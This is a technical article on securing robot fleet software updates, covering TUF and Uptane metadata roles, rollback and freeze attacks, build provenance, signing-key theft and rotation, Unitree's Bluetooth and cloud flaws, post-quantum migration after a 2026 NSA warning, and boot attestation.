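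Signing the add-ons would not have helped, because the arm never checked for a signature. Robots also load files that few people think of as updates, such as maps and scanner settings, and an attacker can use any of these files that the robot accepts without checking.

### What one signature leaves open

*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson et al., 2010) argues that an updater has to verify that an update's content is authentic, that the update is current, and that its parts belong together. A signature on a single file covers only the content, so an attacker can still carry out several attacks using only genuine software.

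In a rollback attack, the attacker gets the robot to install an older signed version and then exploits a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed.

In a freeze attack, the attacker withholds new software versions and keeps answering the robot's update requests with information the robot has already received, so the robot finds no update to install. An attacker could do this for months while the manufacturer believes it has patched the robot.

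A mix-and-match attack combines files that the manufacturer never released together. For example, new navigation software might send speeds in millimetres per second to old motor software that reads them as centimetres per second. The robot would then drive ten times too fast, even though each file passed its own signature check.

Samuel and colleagues examined the update systems of the time and found none that used signed files to show whether an update was current. Those that signed files relied on a single key. ROS 2, an open-source framework that many robots run on, still relies on one key on Ubuntu computers, where it is usually installed through the operating system's package manager. That key signs the index of all its packages.

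### The Update Framework's four roles

Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) to close these gaps. Before downloading any software, a robot downloads four signed lists, known as metadata. A separate role signs each list with its own keys, so an attacker who steals one key can do only part of the damage.

The root role signs a list of the keys the robot should trust for the other roles and the number of signatures each role needs. The robot leaves the factory with a trusted copy of this list. The manufacturer keeps the root keys offline because anyone who controls enough of them can take over all the other roles.

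The targets role signs the list of software files, including each file's size and hash. It can delegate part of this work, for example by letting the company that makes the motor drives sign only motor software.

The snapshot role signs a list of the current version numbers of all targets lists, so the robot can tell which lists belong together. In the example with the two units of speed, the robot would detect that the old motor software came from an earlier list.

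The timestamp role signs a very short file that identifies the current snapshot. The file expires quickly, so a server has to sign a new one at regular intervals, and the timestamp key has to stay online. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* gives this as a reason for separating the timestamp and snapshot roles, since the snapshot key can then stay offline. Someone who steals only the timestamp key can hide a new release until the old snapshot expires, but cannot make a robot install anything.

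The robot checks the root, timestamp, snapshot and targets lists in that order, then compares the software's hash with the one in the targets list. If any check fails, it abandons the update and keeps its current software. It also stops downloading once a file exceeds the expected size, because an attacker could otherwise fill the robot's storage with endless data.

If the timestamp expires after one day, an attacker without the timestamp key can conceal a freeze for at most a day. The robot can then detect that something is wrong, but it still can't get the update. TUF leaves the response to whoever builds the updater. If robots stopped working whenever their timestamps expired, anyone who could block the update server could halt the fleet, so it makes more sense for them to keep running and raise an alarm on the fleet console. Each robot also needs a clock that an attacker can't set back,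 or an expired timestamp will look current.

Attackers can also use rollback protection to block real updates. The Update Framework's *Security* describes a fast-forward attack, in which someone who can sign lists raises their version numbers far above the current ones. The manufacturer's real updates then look like rollbacks, and robots reject them. Under the framework, the manufacturer can recover by replacing the timestamp or snapshot keys, which makes the robots delete the version numbers they had stored for those lists.

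### A robot at version 12 is offered version 9

Robot 17 runs version 12 of the navigation software. Version 9 has a flaw that lets an attacker take over the robot, and the attacker has kept a genuine copy with its valid signature. If Robot 17 checked only the signature, it would install version 9.

TUF numbers its lists separately from the software. Suppose the manufacturer released version 9 with targets list 31, snapshot 41 and timestamp 210, and has since released three more versions and signed many more timestamps. Robot 17 has stored targets list 34, snapshot 44 and timestamp 300. Which check rejects version 9 depends on which keys the attacker has.

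| Attacker's keys | What the attacker sends | What the robot finds |
|---|---|---|
| None | The version 9 file with the current lists | The file's hash doesn't match the one listed for version 12 |
| None | The version 9 file with all the old lists | Timestamp 210 is lower than 300 |
| Timestamp | A new timestamp, 301, that points to old snapshot 41 | Snapshot 41 is lower than 44 |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Timestamp 301 and a new snapshot, 45, that points to old targets list 31 | Targets list 31 is lower than 34 |
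| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | New lists 301, 45 and 35, with version 9 as the current software | Nothing wrong, so it installs version 9 |

In the last case, the attacker could have signed malicious software just as easily. Manufacturers can make that theft harder by requiring signatures from several keys, which the next section covers.

The checks work only if the robot keeps the version numbers it has stored. Fuchsia's *Merge pull request from GHSA-66x3-6cw3-v5gj* (2022) records a repair to go-tuf, a program that implements TUF. Before an update, go-tuf had not been loading the lists it already trusted, so its rollback protection didn't work. The fault was in go-tuf's code, not in TUF's design. A factory reset that erases the stored numbers could also disable rollback protection on a robot.

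### A director for each vehicle

Manufacturers often need to send different software to different machines. A robot with a new scanner needs a new driver, and a hospital may want to stay on a version it has tested. Kuppusamy, Delong and Cappos (2018), in *Uptane*, explain that carmakers met this need with systems that signed updates using a key kept on the server. The server could assemble an update for each car on request, but anyone who broke into it could also sign updates. The Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) describes this as a forced choice between customising updates and staying secure after a break-in.

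Uptane, an update framework for vehicles that builds on TUF, avoids the choice by using two servers. The image repository holds all the software and the signed lists describing it. It is controlled by people and rarely changes, and its most important keys can stay offline. The director is an automated server that selects software for each vehicle and signs the selection with online keys. Each server has its own root, targets, snapshot and timestamp roles.

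The Uptane standard sets out the steps of an update. On a robot they would look like this:

1. The robot sends the director a signed report of the software on each of its computers.
2. The director compares the report with its database of robots and parts. It selects versions that work together and signs a list for this robot.
3. The robot's main computer downloads that list and the matching entries from the image repository.
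4. It checks that both servers give the same file, with the same size and hash, and that the file suits the robot's hardware. Only then does it install the software.

An intruder who controls the director can choose among genuine files but can't add a malicious one, because the image repository has no entry for it. The intruder could still send robot 17, which runs version 12, back to version 9. The image repository may still list version 9 as genuine, so the two servers' records would match. Uptane recommends preventing this with a release counter, a number in the signed description that rises with every release. Robot 17 would then reject version 9 because its counter is lower than the installed version's. The standard doesn't require the counter, so a manufacturer can comply with Uptane and still leave its robots open to rollback by anyone who takes over the director.

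The intruder could also withhold updates, or perhaps choose genuine parts that don't work together, since the director checks which versions are compatible.

Small processors are a weak point. Uptane lets a vehicle's secondary computers check only the director's list if they're too slow or have too little memory for the full procedure. Uptane's deployment guide warns that someone who has the director's targets key and can send data to such a computer could make it install malicious software. On a robot, the smallest processors often drive the motors. The main computer does the full check before passing anything on, which protects the motor controllers as long as the attacker hasn't taken over the main computer.

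The Uptane standard was designed for cars, trucks and motorcycles, but it suggests that it could also work for medical devices and autonomous aircraft. Most of the design should carry over to warehouse robots because they have a similar structure, with one connected computer that passes updates to several smaller ones.

### Malicious code with a valid signature

TUF and Uptane protect software after the manufacturer has signed it. Samuel and colleagues assume that the developer's internal processes are secure, and the Uptane standard treats compromise of the build system as out of scope.

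That assumption has failed more than once. In 2008, an intruder at the Linux company Red Hat got several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a widely used remote login program, signed with the company's genuine key. Samuel and colleagues report that Red Hat believed the key was safe because it was in hardware that nobody could read without physical access. But the intruder could use the key without taking it, by having the signing system sign the files, and there was then no secure way to make customers' computers stop trusting those files.

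The best-known attack on a build server hit SolarWinds, which makes Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. In 2020, malware on the company's build server replaced a source file with an altered version whenever the server compiled Orion, then restored the original, so programmers who looked at the source code saw nothing unusual. SolarWinds signed the compiled software and sent it out as a normal update. The company estimated that up to 18,000 customers installed it. The hidden code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, and the attackers then used it to break into a much smaller number of organisations, including nine US federal agencies.

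A robot manufacturer with the same problem would send the malicious version to its whole fleet, and the update would pass every check in TUF and Uptane. Preventing this requires verifying how the software was built (its build provenance).

One method is a reproducible build, in which the manufacturer sets up its tools so that the same source code always produces the same file, bit for bit. Two separate servers then build version 12, and the manufacturer signs it only if the results match. This comparison would have exposed the SolarWinds malware unless the attackers had also broken into the second server. Making a build reproducible takes some work, because build tools often insert dates, file paths and other details that differ between computers.

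With in-toto, an open framework, the manufacturer signs a plan that lists the steps software should go through and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out. A checker can then confirm that the file that left the build is the one that arrived for signing, and that nobody skipped the tests. The records are less useful if the build server is compromised, because malware that controls the server may be able to record the original source file while compiling an altered one.

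Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) grades how far such records can be trusted. Build level 1 requires a record of the build. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep its signing key out of reach of the build's own steps, which makes false records much harder to produce.

None of these methods detects a harmful change that an authorised programmer makes openly in the source code, though review by a second person might. The Uptane standard recommends combining its protections with tools such as in-toto. The Uptane community has approved Scudo, a proposal for combining Uptane with in-toto, as a possible addition to its deployment guidance.

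### Small devices and a spare copy

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has worked on SUIT, an update format for small connected devices. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines a manifest, a file that describes an update, the devices it is for and the commands for installing it. The software's author signs the manifest, so an intruder on the download server can block an update but can't alter it.

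The device checks the signature first, then whether the update is for its own make and model. It downloads and installs the software and checks the result against the hash. If the program that starts the device repeats these checks at every restart, it will also catch changes to the stored copy. The IETF's steering group, the IESG, has approved the format as a proposed standard. In September 2026 the format was still waiting to be published because a document it refers to was not ready, according to the IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)*.

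SUIT also supports dual partitions, two storage areas that each hold a complete copy of the software. The robot runs version 12 from one area while it writes version 13 to the other, then restarts from the new copy. If version 13 crashes, the robot can start version 12 again. Without a spare copy, a power cut during installation could leave the robot unable to start.

Each new SUIT manifest carries a higher sequence number than the last, and a device must reject any manifest with a lower number than its current one. But Moran and colleagues also allow a device to fall back to the next most recent version if the newest one fails. A designer can reconcile these rules by delaying the change to the device's counter. For example, a robot updating from version 12 to version 13 could raise its counter only after version 13 has run properly for an hour, and could return to version 12 only until then.

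An attacker who knows how to crash version 13 from the network could do so during that one-hour trial and send the robot back to version 12, which still has whatever flaw version 13 repaired. A shorter trial reduces this risk but catches fewer faults.

### Finding a safe moment to install

A robot can't restart for an update as freely as a phone can. A robot arm may be holding a heavy part, a humanoid needs working motor control to stay on its feet, and even a warehouse robot on its charger might have a shelf raised on its pins. The Uptane standard recommends waiting until it is safe to install an update, such as when the vehicle is parked and has a backup of its current software.

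*Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests* (Moran and Takayama, 2026) adds conditions to the signed manifest that control when an update can be installed. The manifest can require a minimum battery charge, a certain time of day, or a particular version on another device. It can also require the local operator's permission, and a priority number helps the operator tell an urgent security repair from a new feature. A device that doesn't understand one of these conditions has to reject the update, so it can't ignore the condition and install at the wrong moment.

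Conditions on when a robot may update can also keep it from ever updating. A warehouse that runs around the clock has no quiet hour, and an operator may withhold permission until after the holiday season. If a restart takes ten minutes and the warehouse can spare four of its forty robots at a time, updating the whole fleet takes 100 minutes. During that time the fleet server has to work with both the old and new versions, so the manufacturer has to test that combination too.

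### Renewed safety assessment and learned models

An update can make a robot less safe with no attacker involved. Suppose the manufacturer measured how far the robot travels after its scanner detects a person, and sized the protective field to match. If an update makes the robot accelerate harder or carry its load differently, that measurement may be wrong. Someone has to decide whether the change affects safety and repeat the relevant tests.

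Manufacturers can limit this work by keeping the safety controller's program separate from the navigation software. A new route planner shouldn't require a full reassessment as long as the safety controller still enforces the same speed limits and fields. The separation also limits what a malicious navigation update can do, provided the same update can't change the safety program.

Uptane allows a manufacturer to require signatures from several roles on the same file. A robot could then refuse new safety software unless both the developers and the safety assessors had signed it. The assessors' signature would prove that they approved that exact file, but not that their tests were adequate.

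Updates increasingly include learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data. TUF needs no modification to distribute them, because it works the same way whatever a file contains. The IETF's *Encrypted Payloads in SUIT Manifests* (2025) lists machine learning models among the payloads that a manifest can deliver encrypted.

Judging what the manufacturer has signed is difficult. Reviewers can read a ten-line change to a program, but retraining may change millions of numbers in a model, and nobody can tell from reading them whether the robot will still slow down near a forklift. The manufacturer has to test the model's behaviour, but tests cover only some of the situations it will meet.

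Training also adds a stage at the start of the pipeline, where an attacker who can slip false examples into the training data may influence the model before anyone signs it. A record of which data went into the model would help investigators trace the problem. Reproducible builds are harder to apply to models, because training the same model twice on parallel processors often produces slightly different weights.

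### When the new version is the problem

Preventing rollback protects a fleet from flaws in old versions, but it can also leave the fleet stuck on a bad new one. Dual partitions solve this only for software that fails quickly and obviously. A version that starts normally but brakes too late on wet floors will pass its trial hour, and by the time anyone notices the fault, the counter will have gone up and the robots can't go back to the previous version.

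In October 2021, Tesla withdrew version 10.3 of its driver assistance software, which it had sent to customers for testing, because it could give false collision warnings and brake the car for no reason. According to Tesla's recall report to the US road safety regulator, which covered 11,704 cars, the company cancelled the update within hours on cars that had not installed it and returned others to version 10.2. It released a corrected version on 25 October.

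The return to version 10.2 was a rollback, and a strict version counter would have blocked it. A manufacturer that uses such a counter can still recover from a faulty update by releasing the old code under a new number. If version 13 is faulty, version 14 can contain the same code as version 12. The robot accepts version 14 because its number is higher, and an attacker can't do the same without the signing keys.

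Reissuing older software as a new release takes longer than pressing a button, because someone has to fetch the offline keys and sign it. The manufacturer could save time by signing version 14 in advance and locking it away. But if version 13 repaired a security flaw, the older code in version 14 would bring the flaw back, and a thief who found the prepared release could roll back the whole fleet with a valid signature. An expiry date on the release would limit this danger to a few weeks.

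The manufacturer may also have to choose between two flawed versions. If version 13 causes false stops and version 12 lets strangers drive the robots, most sites would probably prefer the false stops until version 14 is ready.

### Staged release or fast patching

In a staged release, the manufacturer sends an update to a few robots first and to the rest only if those robots work well. Uptane's director suits this because it already assigns software to each machine separately.

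Suppose a fleet has 1,000 robots. Ten get the new version on the first day, 90 more two days later, and the remaining 900 three days after that. If the new version fails within a day, it disables only the first ten robots.

A staged release is likely to miss rare faults. Suppose a fault appears on average once in 1,000 days of robot operation. The first ten robots run for 20 robot-days before the second stage, which gives a 2% chance of seeing the fault. By the full release, the first 100 robots have run for 320 robot-days, and the chance is still only 27%. Once all 1,000 robots have the update, the fault will appear about once a day.

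The delay leaves robots vulnerable when the update repairs a security flaw. In this schedule, 90 robots wait two days and 900 wait five, so the fleet spends 4,680 robot-days with a flaw the manufacturer already knows how to fix. The release may also help attackers find the flaw, because, as the Uptane standard notes, they can compare an old version with a new one to work out what changed. Someone who obtains the update from one of the first ten robots therefore has five days to attack most of the fleet.

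Staging also gives little protection against deliberately hidden code. The SolarWinds malware could stay inactive for two weeks, so it might have passed all three stages without doing anything visible. Malicious code could also wait for a fixed date and act on every robot at once.

How fast to release an update therefore depends on the flaw. If attackers are already using it, or if anyone on the internet could, the manufacturer may only have time to test the update for a few hours on a handful of robots. A fix for a flaw that requires someone to open the robot's case can wait for the full schedule. Sometimes the manufacturer can gain time by blocking access to the flaw without updating the robots, as DJI and SharkNinja did by changing permissions on their servers. A warehouse can also block the vulnerable service at its firewall while the update is rolled out to the fleet.

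## What happens when a key the fleet depends on leaks, is lost or expires?

Signed updates protect a fleet only while the manufacturer alone can use the signing key. Robots will accept a thief's software as genuine if it is signed with a stolen key, and a manufacturer that loses the key can no longer sign repairs that its robots will accept. A fleet also depends on several other keys, and the damage a thief can do varies with what each key authorizes.

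### Four kinds of key

A device identity key proves to the server which robot is connecting. A setup key protects the first connection between a robot and its owner's phone, often over Bluetooth. A command key lets its holder give orders, as the broker credentials in Yarbo's app did. A software signing key marks updates as genuine.

| Key | What a thief can do | How to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | Pose as that robot, or command others if its permissions are too wide, as with Shark's certificate | The server blocks the old certificate and issues a new one |
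| Setup | Change the settings of a robot within radio range | The manufacturer puts a new key on the robot, usually through an update |
| Command | Give orders to every robot that accepts the key | The operator changes it on the server and in every program that uses it |
| Software signing | Install any software on any robot the thief can send a file to | Every robot has to receive the new public key in a message it already trusts |

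A lost or expired key locks out its rightful users. A robot whose identity certificate has expired can't log in to the server, so it soon runs out of orders. But when a signing key expires, robots keep working with the software they have, so the operator may not notice until an urgent software fix fails to install.

### Two attacks on Unitree's setup keys

Makris and Finisterre, who found the hidden tunnel in Unitree's Go1, published another flaw in the company's robots, which they called UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that an owner sends the robot its Wi-Fi details over Bluetooth, encrypted with keys that Unitree had written into the software. Makris had already made those keys public in July. Anyone with the keys could pass as the owner, and because the robot did not check the Wi-Fi details properly,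 an attacker could use those details to run commands with full administrator rights.

The flaw affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, which share common firmware, according to NVD (2025). Because a compromised robot has Bluetooth and nearby robots accept the same keys, the researchers warned that it could search for other Unitree robots and take them over without anyone's help. If one of forty robots in a hall were compromised, and each compromised robot took over another every five minutes, the attacker would control all forty within half an hour.

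The demonstration that Makris and Finisterre published only restarts a robot. Makris warned that a real attacker could also stop the robot from installing new firmware without the owner noticing, which would block a firmware fix.

The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes for its robots' security problems and would release them soon. Until the fixes arrived, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth.

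On 27 August 2026, security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, an attack on a Unitree G1 EDU humanoid that had its own key. This suggests that Unitree had stopped relying on shared keys for that model, though it's unclear whether the Go2, B2 and H1 got the same change. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. With that key, an attacker within Bluetooth range could exploit a memory error in the robot's Wi-Fi setup and take over the computer that controls its movement.

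A compromised G1 could pass the attack on to the next one in range, but Laflamme tested this only on two robots in one room. Each robot had a different key, which the attacker had to get from the cloud, so Unitree could stop the spread to all robots by changing its server. With the shared keys of 2025, a compromised robot already had the key it needed to attack others, so each robot could be protected only by a change to the robot itself.

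Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, within about two months of Laflamme's report, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. Keys collected before July still work, so a full repair also has to replace them or fix the robot's firmware.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. Modern Robotics reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it should block the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it.

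Bluetooth limited both attacks to robots near each other. At a Chaos Computer Club event in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao described another flaw in Unitree's cloud management that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. Giving each robot its own key doesn't limit an attacker's reach if one server can command all the robots or hand out all their keys.

### When a signing key is in doubt

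The robot framework ROS has had both a possible key theft and an expiring key. In 2019, an intruder broke into the build farm, the servers on which Open Robotics compiled ROS packages. Open Robotics replaced the signing key because someone else might have had a copy.

Users then had to install the new public key before their computers could receive updates again. They also had to remove the old one, because a computer that still trusted it would have accepted packages from anyone who had stolen the old signing key and could get a file to that computer.

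The replacement key expired at the end of May 2021, which stopped ROS package updates. Open Robotics extended the key's validity to 1 June 2025, when updates stopped again on computers without the updated key information. This time Open Robotics had announced the change in advance and introduced a package that installs the repository's key and keeps it up to date. Owners won't have to update the key by hand next time if their robots install the package while their current key is still valid.

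A key can also be unsafe from the day a product is sold. In July 2024, the firmware security company Binarly described PKfail, a problem with Secure Boot, which checks a PC's software as it starts. Whoever holds a PC's platform key decides which other keys Secure Boot accepts. The firmware supplier American Megatrends had provided a test platform key labelled "DO NOT TRUST", which computer makers were supposed to replace. Several makers left it in hundreds of models, and the key's secret half later leaked online.

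Someone with that key and administrator access to an affected PC could make it accept malicious software every time it started. Reinstalling the operating system would not necessarily remove that software. A robot built around an affected PC board would also have the PKfail flaw, though the flaw was not specific to robots. To fix it, each computer maker had to produce a firmware update with a new platform key for its own models.

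According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442*, Unitree protected its updates with encryption, but an attacker could obtain the key material and alter an update that the robot would then accept. The flaw appears to affect all of Unitree's current models. Its severity rating of 7.8 is based on an attack that requires local access and a user's participation, so the flaw alone would not let an attacker take over a fleet from the internet. A signature check avoids this weakness because the robot holds only the public key.

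### How many keys should it take to sign?

Suppose a manufacturer has three signing keys, and each has a 5% chance of being stolen over some period, independently of the others. If each release needs signatures from any two keys, a thief has to steal at least two to sign one. The chance that exactly two are stolen is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, and the chance that all three are stolen is 0.05³, for a total of 0.725%.

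The same rule determines how easily the manufacturer can lock itself out. Suppose that each key instead has a 5% chance of being lost.

| Rule for signing | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the manufacturer can't sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key alone | 5% | 5% |
| Any two of three keys | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| All three keys | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

Requiring all three keys makes it very unlikely that an attacker will steal enough to sign an update, but losing any one key stops all updates. If each key has a 5% chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, nearly three times the risk with a single key. Requiring any two of the three keys reduces the risks of both theft and loss to about a seventh of their single-key levels.

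These figures hold only if the risks to each key are independent. If all three keys are in the same building and there is a 1% chance that one burglary takes them all, the chance that a thief can sign under the two-of-three rule rises from 0.725% to about 1.7%. Manufacturers should therefore give the keys to different people at different sites, preferably on different kinds of equipment.

A robot can enforce the rule by counting signatures, as it does under TUF. Older robots may be able to check only one signature. For them, the manufacturer can use threshold signing, which splits a single key into shares. The holders of enough shares can compute a signature together without assembling the whole key in one place. The robot needs no new software because it checks the result like any other signature.

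### Protecting the keys that matter most

A manufacturer might need its offline root key only once or twice a year, so it can keep the key on a device locked in a safe. Each time, two or three employees meet to sign a new list of trusted keys and carry the signed list out on a memory stick.

A release key has to be available more often. Manufacturers can keep it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files on request but doesn't reveal the key. An intruder who breaks into the signing server can then use the key only while they have access.

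Temporary access to the signing module may be enough for an intruder, as in the 2008 attack on Red Hat, because the files they get signed stay valid afterwards. The module should therefore require a second person's approval and log every file it signs, with a copy of the log kept elsewhere. If the module made 14 signatures but the manufacturer published only 12 releases, someone has to investigate the other two.

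A module that never releases its key protects it well, but the key is lost if the module breaks. Manufacturers usually keep an encrypted backup on a second module, which gives a thief another target.

### Replacing keys on robots that are seldom online

Rotation means replacing a key before anything has gone wrong, and revocation means withdrawing trust from a key before it expires. Both are much easier when a server checks the keys than when each robot does. If a thief copies a robot's identity key, the operator can block that robot's certificate on the message broker, and the thief loses access almost at once. But if someone steals the manufacturer's signing key, each robot has to receive an instruction to stop trusting it, and a robot in storage won't receive one.

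TUF lets such a robot catch up through a chain of root lists. If it went into storage with root list 3 and the current one is list 6, it downloads lists 4, 5 and 6 in order. It accepts each list only if it is signed with enough of the keys named in the previous list and enough of the keys named in the new one. The robot can therefore follow three key changes without anyone visiting it.

The chain doesn't help if the old root keys leak while the robot is switched off. Someone who has enough of them and reaches the robot before the manufacturer does could send it a false list 4. After a routine rotation, the manufacturer can reduce this danger by destroying the old secret keys. It no longer needs them, since it has already used them to sign the list that leads to the new ones.

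Short-lived certificates limit the damage from a leaked key when a revocation message never reaches a robot. If the fleet server's certificate lasts 30 days, a thief who has copied its key can pose as the server for at most 30 days. But a robot whose own identity certificate expires this quickly will be locked out after a few months in storage. One remedy is to give each robot a second, long-lived credential that it can use only to request a new certificate. Before answering the request, the server can check whether the owner has reported the robot stolen.

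A robot also needs the correct time to check whether a certificate has expired. If its clock battery is dead, it may start up with a date years in the past and reject every current certificate as not yet valid. A technician might easily mistake this for an attack.

### The NSA's warning of December 2026

These precautions assume that nobody can calculate a secret key from the public one. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made discoveries that weaken some cryptographic systems now in use. It urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. The announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), describes firmware signatures as hard to update over a device's lifetime.

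The NSA did not name the weakened algorithms. In its accompanying advisory, quoted in *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), it tells organisations to record the algorithms they use for key exchange, signatures and certificates, and to look in particular for any that are missing from its approved lists. Its examples include the signature algorithms DSA, EdDSA, and ECDSA on elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. An algorithm's inclusion among these examples doesn't prove that anyone has found a way to break it.

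Suspicion has fallen on P-256, a very widely used elliptic curve that cryptographers normally consider about as strong as 3,072-bit RSA. Garrett, a security developer who stresses that he is not a cryptographer, points out that the advisory still tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems but makes no such exception for P-256. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256 from 15 March 2027. UNN's *Google and Mozilla are abandoning the cryptographic standard following an NSA warning* names two cryptography specialists who also pointed to P-256, but reports that neither the NSA nor the AI companies had answered questions about it.

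In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name an algorithm either. They wrote that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public, do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of those standards. Early coverage, such as *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), had linked the warning to those papers.

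Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* assumes that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used cryptographic system. If so, a manufacturer's signing key would be an attractive target, because breaking it could give an attacker the whole fleet. The attacker could work out the private key from the public key that every robot carries, without breaking into the manufacturer, so a safe and a security module would offer no protection. The two-of-three rule would offer little if all three keys used the same algorithm. Mozilla mostly uses P-384 and 4,096-bit RSA to check Firefox updates and add-ons, and doesn't believe these are at immediate risk.

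Robot operators shouldn't rely on their browsers to warn them. Chrome's new rule doesn't cover private certificate authorities that an organisation has added itself (Hurst, 2026, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*), and many fleets use such an authority to issue certificates to their robots.

### Changing the signature algorithm

Replacing a key changes a number that the robot stores, while replacing an algorithm also changes the program that does the checking. For a deployed fleet, the work might go like this:

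1. The manufacturer lists every place where a robot checks a signature, including at start-up, before updates and when it connects to a server.
2. It releases an update that contains the new checking program and the new public key. It has to sign this update with the old algorithm, because the robots can't check anything else yet.
3. It signs later releases with both algorithms for a while, so that robots that missed the first update can catch up.
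4. Each updated robot stops accepting files that have only an old signature. Otherwise an attacker who can forge old signatures can ignore the new ones.

The second step is safe only while nobody can forge the old signature. Once someone can, an attacker's update can pass the same signature check as the manufacturer's, and a technician may have to install the manufacturer's update through a cable on a separate network. At 15 minutes per robot, updating a fleet of 1,000 would take 250 hours. Robots coming out of storage would also need to be updated this way.

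The replacement algorithms also need more memory. The NSA has chosen ML-DSA-87 as its signature standard, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. Its signatures are 4,627 bytes long, compared with 64 bytes for ECDSA on P-256. The difference will hardly affect a robot's main computer, but a small processor in a motor drive may not have enough spare memory. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA wants buyers to insist on spare memory and processing power for future algorithms, and to plan to replace hardware when necessary.

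Some robots will need new hardware. The first program a robot runs at power-on is often in permanent memory, with the public key or its hash fixed in the chip. No update can change that program, so it will accept old signatures for as long as the chip is in use. The manufacturer can protect the later stages of start-up, but someone who can forge the old signature and write to the robot's storage can replace those stages too.

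Suppliers are further along with quantum-resistant key exchange than with quantum-resistant signatures, according to a MITRE review summarised in Ivezic's *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (2026). Phones are starting to adopt these signatures, with Android 17 adding them to its start-up checks, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026). From January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. That rule doesn't cover ordinary warehouses, so their operators have to put the requirement in their own contracts. The NSA recommends isolating and monitoring systems that can't be repaired immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

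The choice is harder for device identity keys. Many computers keep them in a security chip called a trusted platform module, and Garrett writes that most of these chips more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. RSA would avoid the suspected weakness in P-256, but signing with it is much slower. An operator could use a stronger key outside the chip, but an intruder could then copy it from the robot's storage. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from the chip costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, the old key in the chip is still the safer option, but the AI companies have not published that cost.

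## Can a robot prove what software it is running?

A compromised robot can report to the fleet console that it is running version 12 while running different software. Attestation gives the operator better evidence. A protected part of the robot's hardware signs a record of the software the robot loaded, and a remote checker compares that record with a list of approved software.

This is a good way to catch software that somebody replaced before the robot started. It reveals much less about what happens afterwards. The checker is also one more server from which an intruder might stop every robot.

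### Refusing, recording and reporting

Suppose an attacker has altered the operating system in robot 17's storage.

With secure boot, each program checks the signature of the next one before starting it. An altered operating system fails the check, and the robot doesn't start. The check needs no network or staff, but the operator may learn only that the robot is offline, not why.

With measured boot, each program computes the hash of the next program, records that hash (called a measurement), and then starts the next program whatever the hash is. Robot 17 starts normally, but its record contains a measurement that matches no approved version.

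The record is useful only if someone reads it. Attestation sends it to a checker in a form that an altered operating system can't forge.

A robot can use all three. Secure boot blocks software without a valid signature, and attestation can catch some of what secure boot lets through. The old version 9 from the rollback example has a valid signature, so secure boot may let it start, but the checker can detect that robot 17 is running it. A manufacturer could find robots stuck in a freeze attack the same way.

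### A register that only moves forward

The robot keeps its record in a measurement register, inside a security chip or a protected part of the processor. Software can't write a value of its choice into the register. It can only submit a measurement, and the register then updates itself:

new value = hash(old value joined with measurement)

The register goes back to zero only when the robot restarts.

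A toy version with two-digit numbers shows the effect. Its "hash" joins two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 53. In the normal start below, the register joins 05 and 71 into 0571, which leaves a remainder of 41.

| Stage | Measurement, normal | Register, normal | Measurement, altered | Register, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power on | | 00 | | 00 |
| Bootloader (starts the operating system) | 58 | 05 | 58 | 05 |
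| Operating system | 71 | 41 | 72 | 42 |
| Navigation software | 64 | 30 | 64 | 24 |

The navigation software is the same in both cases, but the final value is 24 instead of 30. The altered operating system can't remove the evidence, because the bootloader measured it before it ran and every later value depends on 42. In the toy version, an attacker could easily find one more measurement that brings the register back to 30. A real register typically holds 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find such a measurement.

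The final value shows that something changed but not what. The robot also sends a log of the individual measurements, and the checker repeats the calculation. An accurate log (58, 72, 64) produces 24 and shows that the operating system changed. If the altered operating system sends the normal log instead, the checker calculates 30, which doesn't match the 24 in the register.

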